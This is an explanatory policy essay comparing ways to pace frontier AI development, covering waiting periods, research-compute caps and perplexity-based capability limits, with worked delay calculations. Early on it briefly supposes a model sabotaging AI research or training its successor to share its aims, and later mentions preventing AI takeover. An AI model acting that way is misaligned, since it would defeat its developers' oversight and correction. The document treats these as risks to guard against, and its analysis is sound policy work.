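A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Amodei included one in his November outline for federal law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", according to the passage Lifland reproduces, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build successive generations without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

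In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. At the 9x and 35x annual growth rates used earlier, a nine-month-old model has 5 to 14 times less effective compute than the newest one. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

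Suppose model A has just finished training, and building model B would take six months at the old speed of research. Each new model doubles that speed as soon as researchers may use it. Without a wait, B takes three months, C another month and a half, and so on. With a three-month wait before researchers may use each model, they work at the old speed for three months and finish B 4.5 months after A. The table gives the number of months from the completion of A to that of each later model.

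| Model | No wait | Two-week wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| D | 5.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| E | 5.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 |

The delays add up over the generations. A two-week wait postpones B by about a week but E by a month, and a three-month wait postpones E by almost five months. The doubling is an invented assumption, and real research would run into other limits, such as how long experiments take.

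The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed but shows the same pattern. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, the group assumed the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures likewise depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

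Amodei's wording is narrower because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Someone would have to decide what counts as significant, and a company that improved its model in many small steps might never have to wait. A rule based only on a model's age avoids this problem. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also describes a freeze, which would bar all models above a chosen level of capability from AI research and so would also require measuring capability.

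If a new model makes research *r* times as fast, and the next model would take longer than the wait to build, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*).

When a model speeds up research by 20 percent, a 90-day wait to use it sets a company back 15 days. When the model doubles the speed, the same wait sets the company back 45 days. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while models contribute little to research, and more after a jump in research ability, even if nobody has measured the jump. This seems to deserve more attention than the proposals give it, since most other fixed rules burden a company about equally in either case.

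A wait of 60 to 90 days also leaves time for two or three rounds of thorough testing, each a month long. A 14-day wait is too short for even one round, though it is far longer than the 24-hour review that Claude Mythos Preview received before Anthropic's staff began using it.

However, the wait Amodei describes would not stop a company from selling the model on the first day. If a jump had made the model able to coach a novice in making bioweapons, customers could get its advice while the company's researchers were still waiting. Someone could also steal the weights during the wait. A waiting period therefore helps mainly with a lasting speed-up, and with jumps whose danger comes from using the model to build other models.

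Checking that a company has observed a waiting period is harder than checking a date. Lifland points out that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model, and that the company was not getting research done through the version it sells to customers or through a rival's model. They would also need to know about all the company's compute, because undisclosed machines could be running the restricted model.

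### Capping the compute that goes into research

In August, Lifland and colleagues listed several ways to limit compute, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to pace AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A less drastic version would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

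Companies would publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that used the share to make its models more capable would be giving that work to its rivals. The drawback is that a safety project that accidentally produced a better training method would also spread it to everyone.

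The same menu includes a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Those estimates would again rely on the weak methods that Westover criticized in safety cases. A risk of 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent a year.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a single cap of, say, 15 percent on the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research, which includes training new models, running experiments and generating training data (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). In their example, a company without a cap spends 64 percent of its compute on this research and 19 percent on serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. They think this would most likely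 be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

To enforce the cap, a company would log every job on its machines, with the type of chip and the hours used. It would then sort the jobs using AI and human review, counting toward the cap any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

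They concede that this basic procedure would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

How much a cap slows research depends on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

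software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Cutting research compute from 64 to 15 percent without changing labor would reduce progress to about 52 percent of its former speed. But AI systems doing research also run on that compute. If they did all the work, labor would shrink in the same proportion and progress would fall to about 23 percent. A cap should therefore slow progress more as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a lasting speed-up is most likely. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic supports limits of this kind. METR attributed about 80 percent of the company's speed-up to AI assistance, but the share is below half if research compute grew in step with that assistance.

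A cap set as a share of a company's compute has less effect as the total grows. If the total triples every year, 15 percent of the new total will equal 64 percent of the original after about 16 months. A regulator could keep lowering the cap or set a fixed amount instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. But its model assumes away runaway acceleration through software alone, one of the cases a compute limit most needs to handle.

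For these reasons, a cap and a waiting period might work well together. elifland and romeo rate them about equally but slightly prefer the cap. Ignoring politics, they would combine the immediate slowdown from a cap with the longer-lasting benefits of a waiting period.

### Jumps that a compute cap would miss or cause

A cap on research compute should lead to fewer experiments and so fewer breakthroughs per year, but it doesn't limit how large each breakthrough can be. A company could find a much better method in a few small experiments, then use its entire research allowance on one training run that produces a dangerous model, all without exceeding the cap.

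felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* addresses part of this with three limits: a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on smaller amounts and a separate cap on each training run. The tax is for harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption, and the hard caps are for risks that could arise suddenly. A cap on individual runs makes it harder to concentrate compute, but if a new method makes the same compute eight times as effective, a run within the limit can still produce an eightfold jump.

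Some limits could even cause jumps. Lifland warns that if a rule delays training runs while research continues, companies build up better methods that they have not yet used. The first run after the delay can use them all at once. Anthropic's pretraining delay had this effect on a small scale. A cap on research compute avoids most of this problem because it also slows the search for methods.

A government that wants to end the cap would be safer raising it in small steps than abolishing it all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if companies suddenly escape it or the government suddenly lifts it, and if progress can then largely catch up. If a government abolished the 15 percent cap overnight, a company could more than quadruple its research compute within days.

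### Agreed limits on each step in capability

OpenAI's proposal limits the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, summarizes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

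Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, one word fragment at a time. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains that lower values are better and that OpenAI actually reports the logarithm, known as the loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that really came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right fragment of code rose only from 37 to 47 percent between those points. The scale is smooth, but it does not show where a dangerous ability will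 appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which values.

Loss has advantages for catching some jumps. Staff can measure it throughout pretraining without recruiting volunteers or fine-tuning the model, so a company could stop a run very close to an agreed limit. Loss would also reveal an architecture that learned faster, which a limit on compute would miss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

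But Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show almost the same loss for GPT-4o and o1, near 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point gap equals more than a year of progress on Anthropic's earlier trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. A limit based on loss alone would not have registered the move to reasoning models.

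Similarly, TheZvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among publicly available reasoning models, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best ones overall (95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

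Kaplan expects that shift and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path". The training halts of 2026 somewhat support this worry, since they mostly affected reinforcement learning.

Companies also cannot compare their losses directly, because each tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. A company could keep its official loss high by training on less code like that in the test. TheZvi still wants every leading company to publish its figures, because the trend within one company's models is informative even if comparisons between companies are not. That seems right for tracking progress, but a binding limit needs more than published figures. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators working inside the companies.

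A limit on each step in capability is an if-then commitment with a different trigger. Adding capability tests to cover reinforcement learning would bring back the earlier difficulties of deciding how far apart to set the limits, how quickly to test, and who judges whether monitoring is good enough to continue.

### The cost of slowing down too early

Rules that apply without any sign of danger have downsides when there is no danger. felipecalerof argues that pausing too early stops progress when safety work is not especially productive, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. An adjustable cap or tax would waste less, but officials would need some evidence to adjust it. Measurement would therefore still matter, though an error would do less harm than if the whole rule depended on a single test.

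In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that supporters of pacing have not agreed on what it means and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and worries that they will choose a bad version if nobody has prepared a good one.

Some of the benefit might come without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on how much safety knowledge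 the extra compute produces. Capabilities still arrive on the same dates, so staff get no additional time to respond to a jump.

A company can probably adopt a short wait on its own. If each new model made research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back two to three days per model. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set it back 45 days, so two waits would use up a three-month lead. A 15 percent cap would be much harder to adopt alone, because it would cut research compute by more than three quarters from the first day, whether or not AI was speeding up research.

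*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States as a whole has enough of a compute lead to slow down. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might add little delay overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

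Suppose the US and Chinese companies both start with 64 percent of their compute in capabilities research, and only the US company has to cut its share to 15 percent. Its research compute would fall from 3.5 times its rival's to about 0.8 times. Parrack suggests that US companies could instead keep research spending at, say, twice China's level. In this example, that would allow a cap of about 37 percent, which would slow research much less.
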